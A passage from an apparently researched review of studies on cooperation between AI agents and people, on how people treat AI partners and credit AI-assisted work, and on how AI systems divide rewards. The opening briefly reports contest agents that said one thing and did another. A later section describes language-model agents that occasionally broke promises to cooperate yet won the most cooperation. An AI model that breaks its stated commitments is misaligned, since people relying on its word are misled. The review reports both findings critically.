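Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have fitted their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. Entrants also described agents that said one thing and then did another, which may partly be a limitation of the model, Gemma 2. It was small even in 2024, so the average score is weak evidence of what current models can do. Because the teams didn't train the model, the contest didn't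 test whether a model trained to cooperate in one game would also cooperate in another.

### Training with uncertain relationships

One way to prepare agents for strangers is to vary whose interests they share during training. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, calls this approach RUSP. At the start of each episode, the algorithm divides the agents into random groups, and agents in the same group value one another's rewards to a random degree. Each agent gets only noisy information about these relationships, and the amount of noise varies between agents.

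A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the paper shows why this can teach reciprocity. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator loses 2. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own reward by 2 and raises the other's by 4. In a single round, it is worthwhile only if the player's weight on its own reward is below 2/3.

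With two agents, half of the episodes have no sharing, so each agent's weight on its own reward is 1. In the other half, the weight is random and averages 0.5. An agent that knows nothing about its relationship should expect a weight of 0.75 and defect. But a partner that knows and acts on its own weight cooperates only if the two share rewards. If the agent sees such a partner cooperate, it should expect a weight of 0.5 and cooperate too. If it sees the partner defect, it should expect 0.9 and defect.

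An uncertain agent has a reason to copy its partner. When partners copy, even an agent that knows it is selfish can gain by cooperating. Two agents that copy each other can earn 2 in every round, whereas a defector gets 4 once and then nothing.

Baker tested the trained agents in the original game, with no sharing and no uncertainty. They mostly cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained only on their own rewards learned to defect.

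In a three-player version, two players met in each round while the third watched. Baker kept one agent out of the game until the last round, when it played against a program it had only observed. The agent defected more often if the program had always defected than if the program had always cooperated. It had evidently learned to base its choices on how a new partner had treated others.

This kind of cooperation can still exclude people or agents outside the group. In a survival game with three agents and enough food for two, RUSP agents often formed a pair and kept the third away from the food. In some runs, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode.

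### Learning what a group punishes

Agents could also adapt to a new group by learning what it disapproves of. The agents built by Vinitsky and colleagues see every occasion on which one agent could have punished another, and whether it did. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent gets a bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier marks as disapproved, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else.

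With this addition, agents in Allelopathic Harvest were more likely to settle on one colour of berry, and they earned more. They used the punishing beam about as often as ordinary agents, so the improvement came from a change in whom they punished. In the version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, they got better at concentrating on one kind and also earned more.

The resulting norm may not be a good one. Half of the agents in Allelopathic Harvest preferred red berries and half preferred green, yet some groups settled on blue. If agents happen to plant blue early in training and punish those who don't plant at all, their classifiers learn to approve of planting blue, and the agents then reinforce the pattern by acting on those predictions.

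Learning from a public record of punishments should help a newcomer, but Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifiers from learning after an early stage of training. Otherwise, rewards rose at first and then fell, possibly because the classifiers forgot how to judge behaviour that had become rare. An agent with a frozen classifier would keep judging behaviour by its old group's norm if it moved to a group with a different one. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves, which is more realistic in many settings, did better than ordinary agents but worse than agents with the full record.

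### Arbitrary rules as practice

Rules that serve no purpose themselves can help agents learn to enforce useful ones. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent collected it, every further berry was worth only 1 point. The delay made it very hard for agents to learn which berry was responsible.

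Some groups had a taboo against the poisonous berry. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and anyone who punished it gained 15 points while the offender lost 35. An agent that punished an innocent one lost 20 points, so it could expect to gain from punishing only if it was more than 57% sure that its target had broken a rule. The taboo helped because punishment could come long before the poison took effect.

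Other groups had a second taboo, against a harmless berry, so agents were punished for eating good food. Yet these agents learned to punish violations and obey the taboos faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of training. Köster and colleagues had expected the extra rule to give agents more practice in enforcement. More rule-breaking also gives agents more chances to earn reward by punishing, so they can discover sooner that punishment earns reward.

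The agents didn't have to work out or agree on the rules, because the game marked offenders and gave rewards for punishing them. The experiment therefore shows how agents can learn to enforce an existing rule, but not how a group acquires one.

Arbitrary rules may also be useful when a group's membership changes. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) includes a formal model in which groups with more of these "silly rules" earn more, provided that the rules impose no burden. Members can use silly rules to check whether the group still enforces its rules, without waiting for someone to break an important one. A newcomer could do the same before deciding whether to rely on the group.

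### When cooperation has carried over

Baker's experiments give the clearest examples of cooperation with new partners. Two features of the training were crucial: some agents knew more than others about their relationships, and agents sometimes played against earlier versions of their partners. Reciprocity never emerged when agents in the same group shared rewards almost equally and knew this for certain. Remembering how a particular agent had behaved several rounds earlier was harder still, and agents learned to do it only if they often played against earlier versions. These results fit McKee and colleagues' finding that populations with varied social preferences developed more general policies.

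Agents also need to see what others have done. Baker's agents could observe past moves, and in Allelopathic Harvest an agent's colour shows what it last planted. The same strategies would be of little use in the hidden-gifts game described earlier, where agents can't tell who helped them.

A fixed division of labour is risky if the mix of cooperators and defectors changes. Leibo and colleagues recommend training generalists that take on roles in response to what others are doing. They also suggest having several agents that can fill each role.

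The evidence on new payoffs is more limited. Baker's agents cooperated without shared rewards, but their training had included episodes without sharing. Of the methods described earlier, LIO performed poorly when payoffs were rescaled, while DRIVE's exchange rule still favours cooperation.

Transfer to a new task is the hardest kind to test with Melting Pot agents, because what they can see and do differs between games. An agent trained in Cleanup can't be placed in Harvest, for example. Language models can attempt any game someone describes to them. The Concordia contest tested them only on variations of five familiar dilemmas, yet some agents did much worse than they had in development. In Malenfant's game, an even smaller change, to which option was unsafe, made teams with optimised prompts fail. Abels and colleagues found that a model's play in one social dilemma helped to predict its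 play in others, but that shows a consistent tendency in the model rather than a sharing norm learned in one game and applied in another.

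## How do people divide payoffs and credit with AI?

People tend to offer less to a partner they believe is AI, and to pay less for work done with AI's help. In a three-player bargaining experiment, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled human, although all the players were human. In other settings the label has made no clear difference, particularly when people couldn't single out the AI player or had learned that it played fairly.

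### The cost of an AI label

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people in the United States bargained online in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had 12 points to divide. Any two players could settle the division by holding the same proposal for ten seconds, so the third could end up with nothing. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Each player saw a "Human" or "AI" label on both opponents but never learned their own. Groups and labels stayed the same throughout.

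People made every decision, so the experiment measures reactions to a label, not how AI agents bargain. Players labelled AI didn't know they had the label, so it couldn't have made them bargain less hard. The table covers groups that contained both labels.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player joined the agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
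| Average payoff in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the earnings gap between players labelled human and players labelled AI to the worse terms AI-labelled players received, and 29% to their exclusion from agreements. When all three players agreed to a division, those labelled human still earned about £0.12 more than those labelled AI. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out. Guaranteeing a place in every agreement would therefore do less to close the gap for AI-labelled players than for women.

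Players labelled AI were offered worse terms from the first proposal. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.33 points to the human and 2.39 to the AI. Players labelled AI also favoured the human, offering 3.23 points compared with 2.58 for the other AI. Players labelled AI were sometimes excluded as well. The paper's counts imply that when two of the three players were labelled human, about 46% of two-player agreements were between those two, compared with the third expected by chance.

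Players gained little, if anything, by treating AI partners differently. In two-player agreements, they kept an average of 5.37 points with an AI partner and 5.26 with a human one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap hardly changed over the ten rounds, even though the supposed AI players were human. This may be because delay reduced everyone's earnings, so a player who kept getting low offers had reason to accept some of them. Their opponents would then have had no reason to offer more. The experiment can't show whether players expected AI to settle for less or thought it deserved less.

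### When behaviour matters more

Two of the same researchers found no effect of the label in a public-goods game. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, analysed 236 people who played in groups of three humans and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided them equally among the four players, so each token returned only 0.375 tokens to the player who contributed it. Some groups saw the bot labelled as human, and others saw it labelled as AI. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round.

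Under both labels, average contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of about −4 to +3. That interval lies within ±5 tokens, the smallest difference the researchers had decided would matter. The label also had no clear effect on a single Prisoner's Dilemma played afterwards. Mutzner and colleagues call this pattern "bounded normative equivalence", meaning that people followed the same norms of cooperation under either label, at least when they saw only the group's total.

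The result may be less precise than it looks because the analysis treats participants as independent, although each group included three participants who responded to one another. The researchers also added the equivalence test after registering their plan.

The bot's behaviour had no clear effect either. People contributed somewhat more after others had contributed more, but groups did about equally well with a bot that gave everything and a bot that gave nothing. The experiment therefore suggests that a group total can obscure both the label and the conduct of one member, but it doesn't show that good conduct overcomes the label.

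*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for that. The machine penalty is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. In this experiment, 1,152 participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner each round, after exchanging two rounds of messages. They knew whether their partners were people or machines. The machines were language-model agents with one of three sets of instructions. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between how often people cooperated with each kind of agent and with other people.

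| Agent | Instructions | Difference from human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Balance its own and the joint interest, slightly favouring its own | −0.11 (within chance) |
| Cooperative | Help its human partner | −0.52 |
| Selfish | Maximise its own payoff | −0.97 |

Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as much as they did with other people, although the study could have missed slightly lower cooperation. The cooperative agents cooperated almost every time, yet people often exploited them. Participants who had met cooperative agents were split on whether others would return the favour or exploit it. Those who had met fair agents expected more cooperation from others than participants in human pairs did. Such expectations were the strongest predictor of a person's own choices.

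Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with fair agents, which occasionally broke a promise to cooperate. People cooperated less with agents that never broke promises and least with agents that often did. This doesn't mean that an agent should break promises, because the three kinds of agents also differed in their messages and goals, and any of these differences could explain why people preferred the fair ones.

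### Group size, feedback and partner choice

Group size may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. *Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta, 2024) found less of one kind of trust between partners in human–AI pairs than in human pairs, but no difference in team trust between human–AI and all-human teams of three. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the bargaining groups also had three members.

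Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the human majority in their groups may have protected against a machine penalty. In the bargaining game, however, the gap was larger with a human majority (£0.223 per round) than with an AI majority (£0.117). A human majority may help when everyone shares the proceeds equally, but in bargaining, two players can also form a majority against the third.

The kind of feedback probably matters more. Participants in the public-goods game saw only the total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done. They also couldn't give the bot less without giving the two other humans less, because every contribution benefited all four players equally. In the bargaining game, players set a separate share for each opponent. A public-goods game that revealed individual contributions but still divided the proceeds equally would help show which of these differences matters.

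In partner-choice experiments with 975 participants, people came to prefer trustworthy AI partners over human ones as they gained experience (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*). Labelling partners as AI or human can help people learn this if the two behave differently, but in the three-player bargaining game the label did not indicate how a player would behave.

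### Does it matter who receives the AI's earnings?

People may believe that giving an AI agent less than its fair share harms nobody. Fu, Hanaki and Wang tested this in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (2026), in which 78 participants at the University of Osaka bargained over 100 points. One group bargained with other people, and another with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose points went to nobody. A third group also bargained with GPT-5.4, but the model's points could determine another participant's pay.

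The first player made an offer. If the second player rejected it, they made a counteroffer, and if that failed, the first player made a final offer. Each delay cut the value of the first player's points to 60% and the second player's to 40%. The table shows people's average opening offers and how often they accepted an opening offer of less than half.

| Opponent | Average offer to the opponent | Unequal offers accepted from the opponent |
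|---|---|---|
| Person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| AI | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| AI whose earnings could go to a person | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People offered AI less even when its earnings could go to a person, but that possibility made them more willing to accept unequal offers.

GPT-5.4 nearly always opened by offering the second player 40 of the 100 points. The second player couldn't gain by rejecting that, because even all 100 points would have been worth only 40 to them after one delay. Even when nobody received GPT-5.4's points, people gave up money to deny it those points, rejecting 14% of its unequal offers.

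The percentages make the rise in acceptance look more certain than it is, because each row reflects the decisions of only 26 people. The researchers also mentioned the human link only indirectly, by telling participants that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings. They didn't say that the points participants left to an AI might go to someone else. The agent that could affect a participant's pay would have played against another participant, but anyone who thought it was their own opponent had a selfish reason to accept. Accepting an offer of 40 would leave the AI with 60, so a participant who thought they were equally likely to receive either amount would expect 50 on average.

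Godazgar and colleagues also varied whom the AI represented. Some groups read that their opponents might include independent AI agents, and others that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. The earnings gap was £0.160 per round for independent agents and £0.148 for delegates. These similar gaps provide little evidence that representing a person helps, although the experiment narrowly failed to rule out a difference of £0.071, the smallest they considered meaningful.

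AI received low offers in both experiments, even when a person stood to benefit. The other results may differ because rejecting an offer had different consequences. In Osaka, it reduced the total available to both sides, while in the three-player game, a player could reject an AI delegate's proposal and agree with the other opponent instead.

*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes similar reactions to delegation. People showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew AI was making a partner's decisions, but behaved normally when they weren't sure whether it was. Someone who uses an AI negotiator may therefore get a better deal by not mentioning it.

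### Effort for AI teammates

People may do more for a teammate they know is artificial than for one that seems human. *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams* (Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in Berlin in which each team member had their own part of a task but could step in on a teammate's part. The teammates were all computer programs that behaved identically, but some had human-like cues and others were labeled as artificial.

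Participants put about one-third less effort into helping the human-like teammates, both with fixed pay and when teams competed. Getu and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which people get less satisfaction from helping a teammate who seems human. People might also hesitate to interfere with a person's work, or trust an artificial teammate less to finish its part.

People who help AI teammates more therefore aren't necessarily being generous. And if a person quietly makes up for an AI teammate's failures, anyone who sees only the finished work may give the AI too much credit.

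### How language models divide money

People can infer little about the offers they will get from the label "AI", because language models differ so much. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models make offers in the ultimatum game described earlier, in which people typically offer 40% to 50%. The amounts ranged from $10 to $10,000.

| Model | Average share offered |
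|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 44.1% |
| Mistral, 7B | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 67.9% |

Offers varied widely around these averages depending on the situation. When playing for itself, the larger Llama model offered another AI about 92% of $10, but it advised a person in the same position to offer about 20%. On average, DeepSeek's model offered people 27 percentage points more than it offered AI, while Gemma offered them 24 points less. Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the amount grew.

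Araujo and Uhlig warn that the most generous models would represent a profit-maximising firm poorly. The same inconsistency would be a problem in AI systems that allocate rewards to people. However, all six models are small or superseded. GPT-5.4 was far more predictable in Osaka, where 253 of its 260 opening offers were exactly 40 points. That experiment used a single prompt and always 100 points, so it is only weak evidence of how GPT-5.4 would behave in other situations.

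### Pay for work done with AI

People also have to decide how much credit a worker deserves when AI did part of the job. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found in 13 studies with 4,956 participants that people consistently paid workers less if the workers had used AI. The penalty appeared across different tasks, kinds of worker and forms of payment, and also affected real payments to gig workers.

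Participants thought that workers who used AI had put in less effort and were less responsible for the main ideas. Workers who kept control of the main creative part of a task avoided most of the pay penalty. Employment contracts that didn't permit pay cuts also reduced it.

Some people will give up their own money to punish AI use. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) had workers count emojis in five grids for £0.20 per correct answer. Some workers could look up a language model's answer, which was always right. A separate group of 491 people in the UK then each received 40 tokens worth a penny apiece, which they could spend to reduce the bonuses of workers who had answered everything correctly. Each token removed 5 pence from a worker's £1 bonus and gave the spender nothing.

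The table shows the average share of the bonus that people destroyed. In one condition, they saw how often a worker had actually used the model, and in the other, they saw only what the worker had reported.

| Tasks done with the model | Actual use | Self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

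Workers who had no access to the model lost about 10% of their bonus, so some participants destroyed money regardless of what the worker did. When workers made full use of the model, at least half of the participants destroyed no more than 20% of the bonus, but a smaller number who destroyed much more raised the average to 36%.

Niszczota and Grützner connect this punishment with inequity aversion. But in Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, only payoffs matter, and every worker had earned the same £1 bonus. Envy of that bonus might explain why people punished workers who hadn't used the language model, but it can't explain why they punished users more. The people punishing seem to have judged how the worker earned the money.

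Workers also have a financial reason to lie about using the model. A worker who used it for all five tasks could expect to lose about 32 pence by reporting it but only 12 pence by denying it. Participants seem to have suspected that some workers lied, because they punished workers who reported no use slightly more than workers whose records showed none. That difference was less than 2 percentage points, much smaller than the effect of using the model.

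Regular users of language models increased their punishment less than other people did as a worker's use of the models rose. Knowing more about the technology, or liking technology in general, made no clear difference.

### Credit and reputation

AI use affects reputations as well as pay. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes a study in which 1,215 participants rated fictional employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague, or no help. The participants judged employees with AI help to be lazier and less competent than those in the other two groups, so the penalty wasn't just for needing help.

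McGuire, in *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, compared creators who worked with AI to those who worked with another person. Evaluators saw no reliable difference in the quality of the work, but they thought the creators who used AI had made less effort and were less competent, and they trusted them less.

These judgments can affect who gets ahead. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when a human-resources manager could see how much they used it. When workers took the manager's role, they ranked others mainly by accuracy, but a worker who was 10 percentage points less accurate could still rank higher by relying less on AI. Being evaluated this way themselves didn't make the workers more lenient.

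Giving less credit for AI-assisted work is sometimes reasonable. A worker who copies all five emoji counts from a reliable model adds almost nothing to what the model would have produced alone, so the worker's difference reward is close to zero. Ranking a less accurate worker above one who used AI is harder to defend. An employer might do so to find out who could manage without AI, but if AI will remain available, the employer gives up accuracy and discourages workers from using a helpful tool.

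Employers can also give AI too much credit. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes Aubrey, who spent more than a year on a project to speed up a medical manufacturing process. Her manager then asked her to present it to senior leaders as if Claude had done the work. Christoph Riedl, one of Kim's co-authors, told the outlet that when managers don't know how a worker used AI, they assume AI reduced the worker's agency.

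Software that records who did what could correct that assumption, and it would help workers who did the main thinking themselves. But in the emoji experiment, people punished the heaviest AI users slightly more when they saw how much those workers had actually used AI than when they had only the workers' own reports.

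## How should an AI system divide rewards among people?

An AI system that divides rewards among people has to apply some standard of fairness, and reasonable standards conflict. In experiments, people have tended to prefer rules that reward those who contribute a large share of what they have and give little to free-riders. But a rule that most people prefer can still treat some of them badly. Language models also evaluate contributions differently than people do.

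### Four standards, four divisions

Suppose Ana has 10 coins and pays 5 into a shared fund, Ben has 4 and pays in all 4, and Cleo has 2 and pays in 1. The fund multiplies the 10 contributed coins by 1.6, so there are 16 to divide.

| Standard | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Proportion to output | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Proportion to effort | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Priority to the worst off | 2.33 | 7.33 | 6.33 |

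Output means the number of coins someone paid in. The second row is also the Shapley value, because each coin adds 1.6 to the fund no matter who else pays in. Effort means the fraction of their coins that someone paid in, so Ana and Cleo, who each paid in half, get the same. The last row makes the lowest final holding, including the coins people kept, as high as possible, and everyone ends up with 7.33.

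That row treats the contributions as fixed. If Ana expected to get back only 2.33 of her 5 coins, she would do better to keep all 10. The fund would then pay out 8, and Ben and Cleo could have no more than 4.5 each. The philosopher John Rawls allowed for this problem by accepting inequalities that benefit the worst off.

### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues let participants vote between rules. Four players received coins in each of ten rounds and decided how many to pay into a fund like the one above. One player always received 10 coins. The other three received fewer, in equal amounts, except in some groups where they also received 10.

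The researchers first had 756 people play under the equality, output and effort rules. Contributions fell over time under equality and rose under the output rule. Under the effort rule, the poorer players learned to pay in more, but the richest player did not, because contributing could leave that player worse off. Suppose the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and all pay in everything. The effort rule pays each of them 6.4 coins, so the richest player loses 3.6. If that player keeps the 10 coins instead, the others get only 3.2 each.

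Koster and colleagues then trained a neural network to find a more popular rule:

1. They trained simulated players to imitate how people had contributed in earlier games, using data from about 4,000 participants.
2. They had the simulated players vote for whichever rule paid them more relative to the coins they started with, which had best predicted people's votes.
3. The network, which saw only the current round, learned to divide the fund so as to win votes against the effort rule, the strongest of the hand-designed rules.
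4. New participants played ten rounds under each of two rules and voted. The more votes a rule received, the more likely the group was to play the final bonus rounds under it.

| Rival to the learned rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equality | 66.2% |
| Output | 60.8% |
| Effort | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The paper reports 2,508 participants for the first three comparisons but 3,260 votes. The referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They rewarded the poorer players too little for contributing generously.

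The learned rule paid people roughly in proportion to effort, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. This penalty was probably important to the rule's success. When all four players start with the same number of coins, the output and effort rules are identical and there is no initial inequality to correct, yet the learned rule won 64.5% of the votes against the effort rule. In the most unequal groups it won 47.4%, which was not reliably different from an even split.

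### Can a popular rule wrong a minority?

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. In their unequal groups, the three poorer players could always outvote the richest. The simulated votes also favoured redistribution, because they depended on each player's payout relative to their starting coins. Moving one coin from a player who started with 10 to a player who started with 2 lowers the first player's relative payout by 0.1 and raises the second's by 0.5.

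The ability to stop contributing protected the richest player. The rule trained on self-interested simulated players paid out mainly to the poorer players, and real participants in the richest position soon stopped contributing. This hurt everyone, including the poorer players, and the rule lost the vote.

A minority whose contributions the others don't need has no such protection. If one member of a four-person team is too ill to contribute even half of the expected amount, the learned rule would pay that person almost nothing, and the other three might happily vote for it. Koster and colleagues suggest changing the training objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. Someone would then have to decide whom to protect and how strongly, but voting was attractive partly because researchers didn't have to choose the values themselves.

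### Keeping a common resource going

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a different objective for a later system: the total that all players kept. The game starts with a pool of 200 units, the most it can hold. In each round, the system hands out units from the pool to four players, who decide how much to return, and the returned units grow by 40%. If the system hands out everything and the players return five-sevenths of it, the pool refills and they keep 57 units between them every round. If they all keep everything, the game ends.

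The experiments involved 4,952 people in total. In the first, 640 people played in groups of four, with 40 groups under each rule.

| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Shares proportional to the last return | 60% | 0% |
| An even mix of the two | 30% | 30% |
| Learned rule | 65% | 55% |

(The paper describes the last figure as 55% "of these" 26 surviving games, but that isn't a whole number of games, so it probably means 22 of all 40.)

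Equal shares encouraged free-riding. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and so could never return anything again. The learned rule also cut off players who kept everything, but usually for only one to five rounds, after which they received a generous offer. It divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller. Players took home about 150% more in total under the learned rule than under the proportional rule, and inequality was lower, with a Gini coefficient (where 0 means complete equality) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4.

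The researchers then wrote a simple rule that behaves similarly. With R units in the pool, player i receives

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (i's share of the last round's returns), where w = (R/200)²²

The table shows what this offers a player who returned nothing in the last round.

| Units in the pool | Weight on equal shares, w | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
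| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Players who free-ride therefore have to wait until the others have almost refilled the pool, but they then get enough to start contributing again. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the learned one, and their earnings were more equal. In a third, with 80 groups per rule, players earned more in total under a retrained network, but their earnings were again less equal than under this rule.

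Players nevertheless preferred the simple rule and rated it fairer and easier to understand. The comparison was biased towards the rule, because the researchers had explained how it worked but had told players only the network's objective. But an organisation would face the same difference, since it can explain a formula to its staff more easily than a neural network.

Groups seem to earn more as they gain experience with the network's rule. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained network but fell under the proportional rule. All participants came from the UK and the US, and the researchers caution that the same principles may not work in more complex settings.

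### Guaranteeing each teammate a minimum

Teams also have to divide turns, tools and attention. A system that maximizes only the team's output will give nearly everything to the best performer. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds a guaranteed minimum share for each person.

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value, as a gambler chooses among slot machines. Here the options are teammates whose skill the algorithm has to learn. A standard method adds each person's average score so far to a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as that person takes more turns, and picks the person with the highest total. Over time, weaker teammates hardly ever get a turn.

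Claure and colleagues' main version reserves some turns in advance. With two people and a minimum of 25%, each person gets one reserved turn in every block of four, and the standard method assigns the other two. Another version makes some choices at random, so it guarantees the minimum only on average.

The researchers prove that their algorithm learns who is more skilled about as efficiently as the standard method. When the difference in skill is fixed, the loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of turns. However, they compare the algorithm with an ideal allocator that also has to respect the minimum, so the proof doesn't count the reward lost because of the minimum. If one person scores 10 per turn and the other 6, always choosing the first would average 10. A 25% minimum lowers the average to at most 9, and a 50% minimum lowers it to 8, however much the algorithm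 learns.

No such loss appeared when 282 people played a version of Tetris in pairs. The algorithm decided who controlled the next seven pieces and guaranteed each player a minimum share of 25%, 33% or 50%. Team scores did not differ significantly between these conditions, though the median score was higher with higher minimums. With fewer than 50 pairs per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss, and it had no condition without a minimum. Weaker players tended to score less per turn when the minimum was lower, and Claure and colleagues suggest that these players may have tried less hard. If so, a person's performance depends partly on how many turns they get, whereas the algorithm treats skill as fixed.

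The weaker players trusted the system significantly more with a 33% minimum than with a 25% minimum. A 50% minimum also raised trust compared with 25%, but that difference was just short of significant. The evidence is modest, because the overall test statistic for trust corresponds to a p-value of about 0.045, not the 0.025 that the paper gives. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three minimums. One participant noticed that the better player got more turns and wrote that this "makes sense but was why it felt unfair".

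### When people prefer different tasks

People may also care about which tasks they get. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) had a simulated robot assign cookie-decorating tasks to pairs in a virtual bakery. Participants differed in how fast they could decorate each kind of cookie and in which designs they liked. Each participant's teammate was a program that they believed was a person.

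The researchers designed their first fair algorithm to balance how much each teammate worked on tasks they were good at and tasks they liked. In a test with six people, teams completed an average of 19.2 cookies with this algorithm and 24.6 with one that optimized only for efficiency. Simulations had predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7, but participants rated the fair algorithm 3.33, compared with 2.67 for the efficient one. The most capable participants wanted more of the work they were best at, which the fair algorithm had taken away from them.

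Chang and colleagues then turned to the psychologist J. Stacy Adams's theory of equity, in which a division is fair if everyone has the same ratio of outcomes to inputs. Their measure of unfairness is the difference between the two teammates' values of

(preference scores of the tasks received, added up) / (speed scores for each kind of task, added up)

The new algorithm gives this measure a weight of 30% and efficiency a weight of 70%. In a test with seven people, teams using it completed 14.5 cookies on average, about 11% fewer than the 16.3 completed with the efficient algorithm. Overall fairness ratings were almost the same, at 5.00 and 4.86, but participants thought the new algorithm took their preferences into account more fairly (5.14 compared with 3.71). Of the four people asked which robot they would work with again, two chose each.

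These samples are too small to show which algorithm people would generally prefer. The formula is also a questionable standard of fairness, because its inputs measure what people can do rather than what they did. Under it, a fast worker who hardly tries has the same claim to pleasant tasks as an equally fast worker who tries hard.

### Language models reward output, people reward effort

An organisation might instead ask a language model who deserves a bonus. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 judge teammates as people do. In 55 scenarios, two contestants tried to lift a box together. The prompt stated each contestant's strength, effort as a percentage of that strength, and resulting force. The models rated from 0 to 10 how much blame or credit each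 contestant deserved and, in a second experiment, how large a bonus. The researchers compared these ratings with people's ratings from earlier studies.

The models followed the output standard from the earlier example, while people followed the effort standard. Suppose one contestant has a strength of 10 and uses 40% of it, while the other has a strength of 5 and uses 80%, so both exert a force of 4. The models tended to treat such contestants alike, but people gave more credit and a larger bonus to the weaker one, who had tried harder. When two contestants made the same effort, people treated them about equally, but the models generally favoured the stronger one.

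The table shows how closely each model's ratings correlated with people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Judgment | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame after failure | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Credit after success | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Bonus after failure | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bonus after success | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The high correlations for credit are misleading. Someone who tries harder usually also exerts more force, so a judge who rewards effort and a judge who rewards force can mostly agree. They disagree when a strong person makes little effort or a weak person tries hard, and in those cases the choice of standard affects who gets the bonus.

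People's judgments of blame and credit also depended on whether either contestant could have changed the result by putting in more or less effort. For bonuses, effort alone predicted their ratings almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.98. This preference for rewarding effort may help explain why people pay workers less for using AI, since they assume those workers tried less hard.

This doesn't mean that a model should always reward effort. The prompt stated everyone's effort exactly, but an employer usually sees only results, and a bonus for effort would encourage people to look busy. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a prompt emphasising effort might bring models closer to human judgments, but they did not test this.

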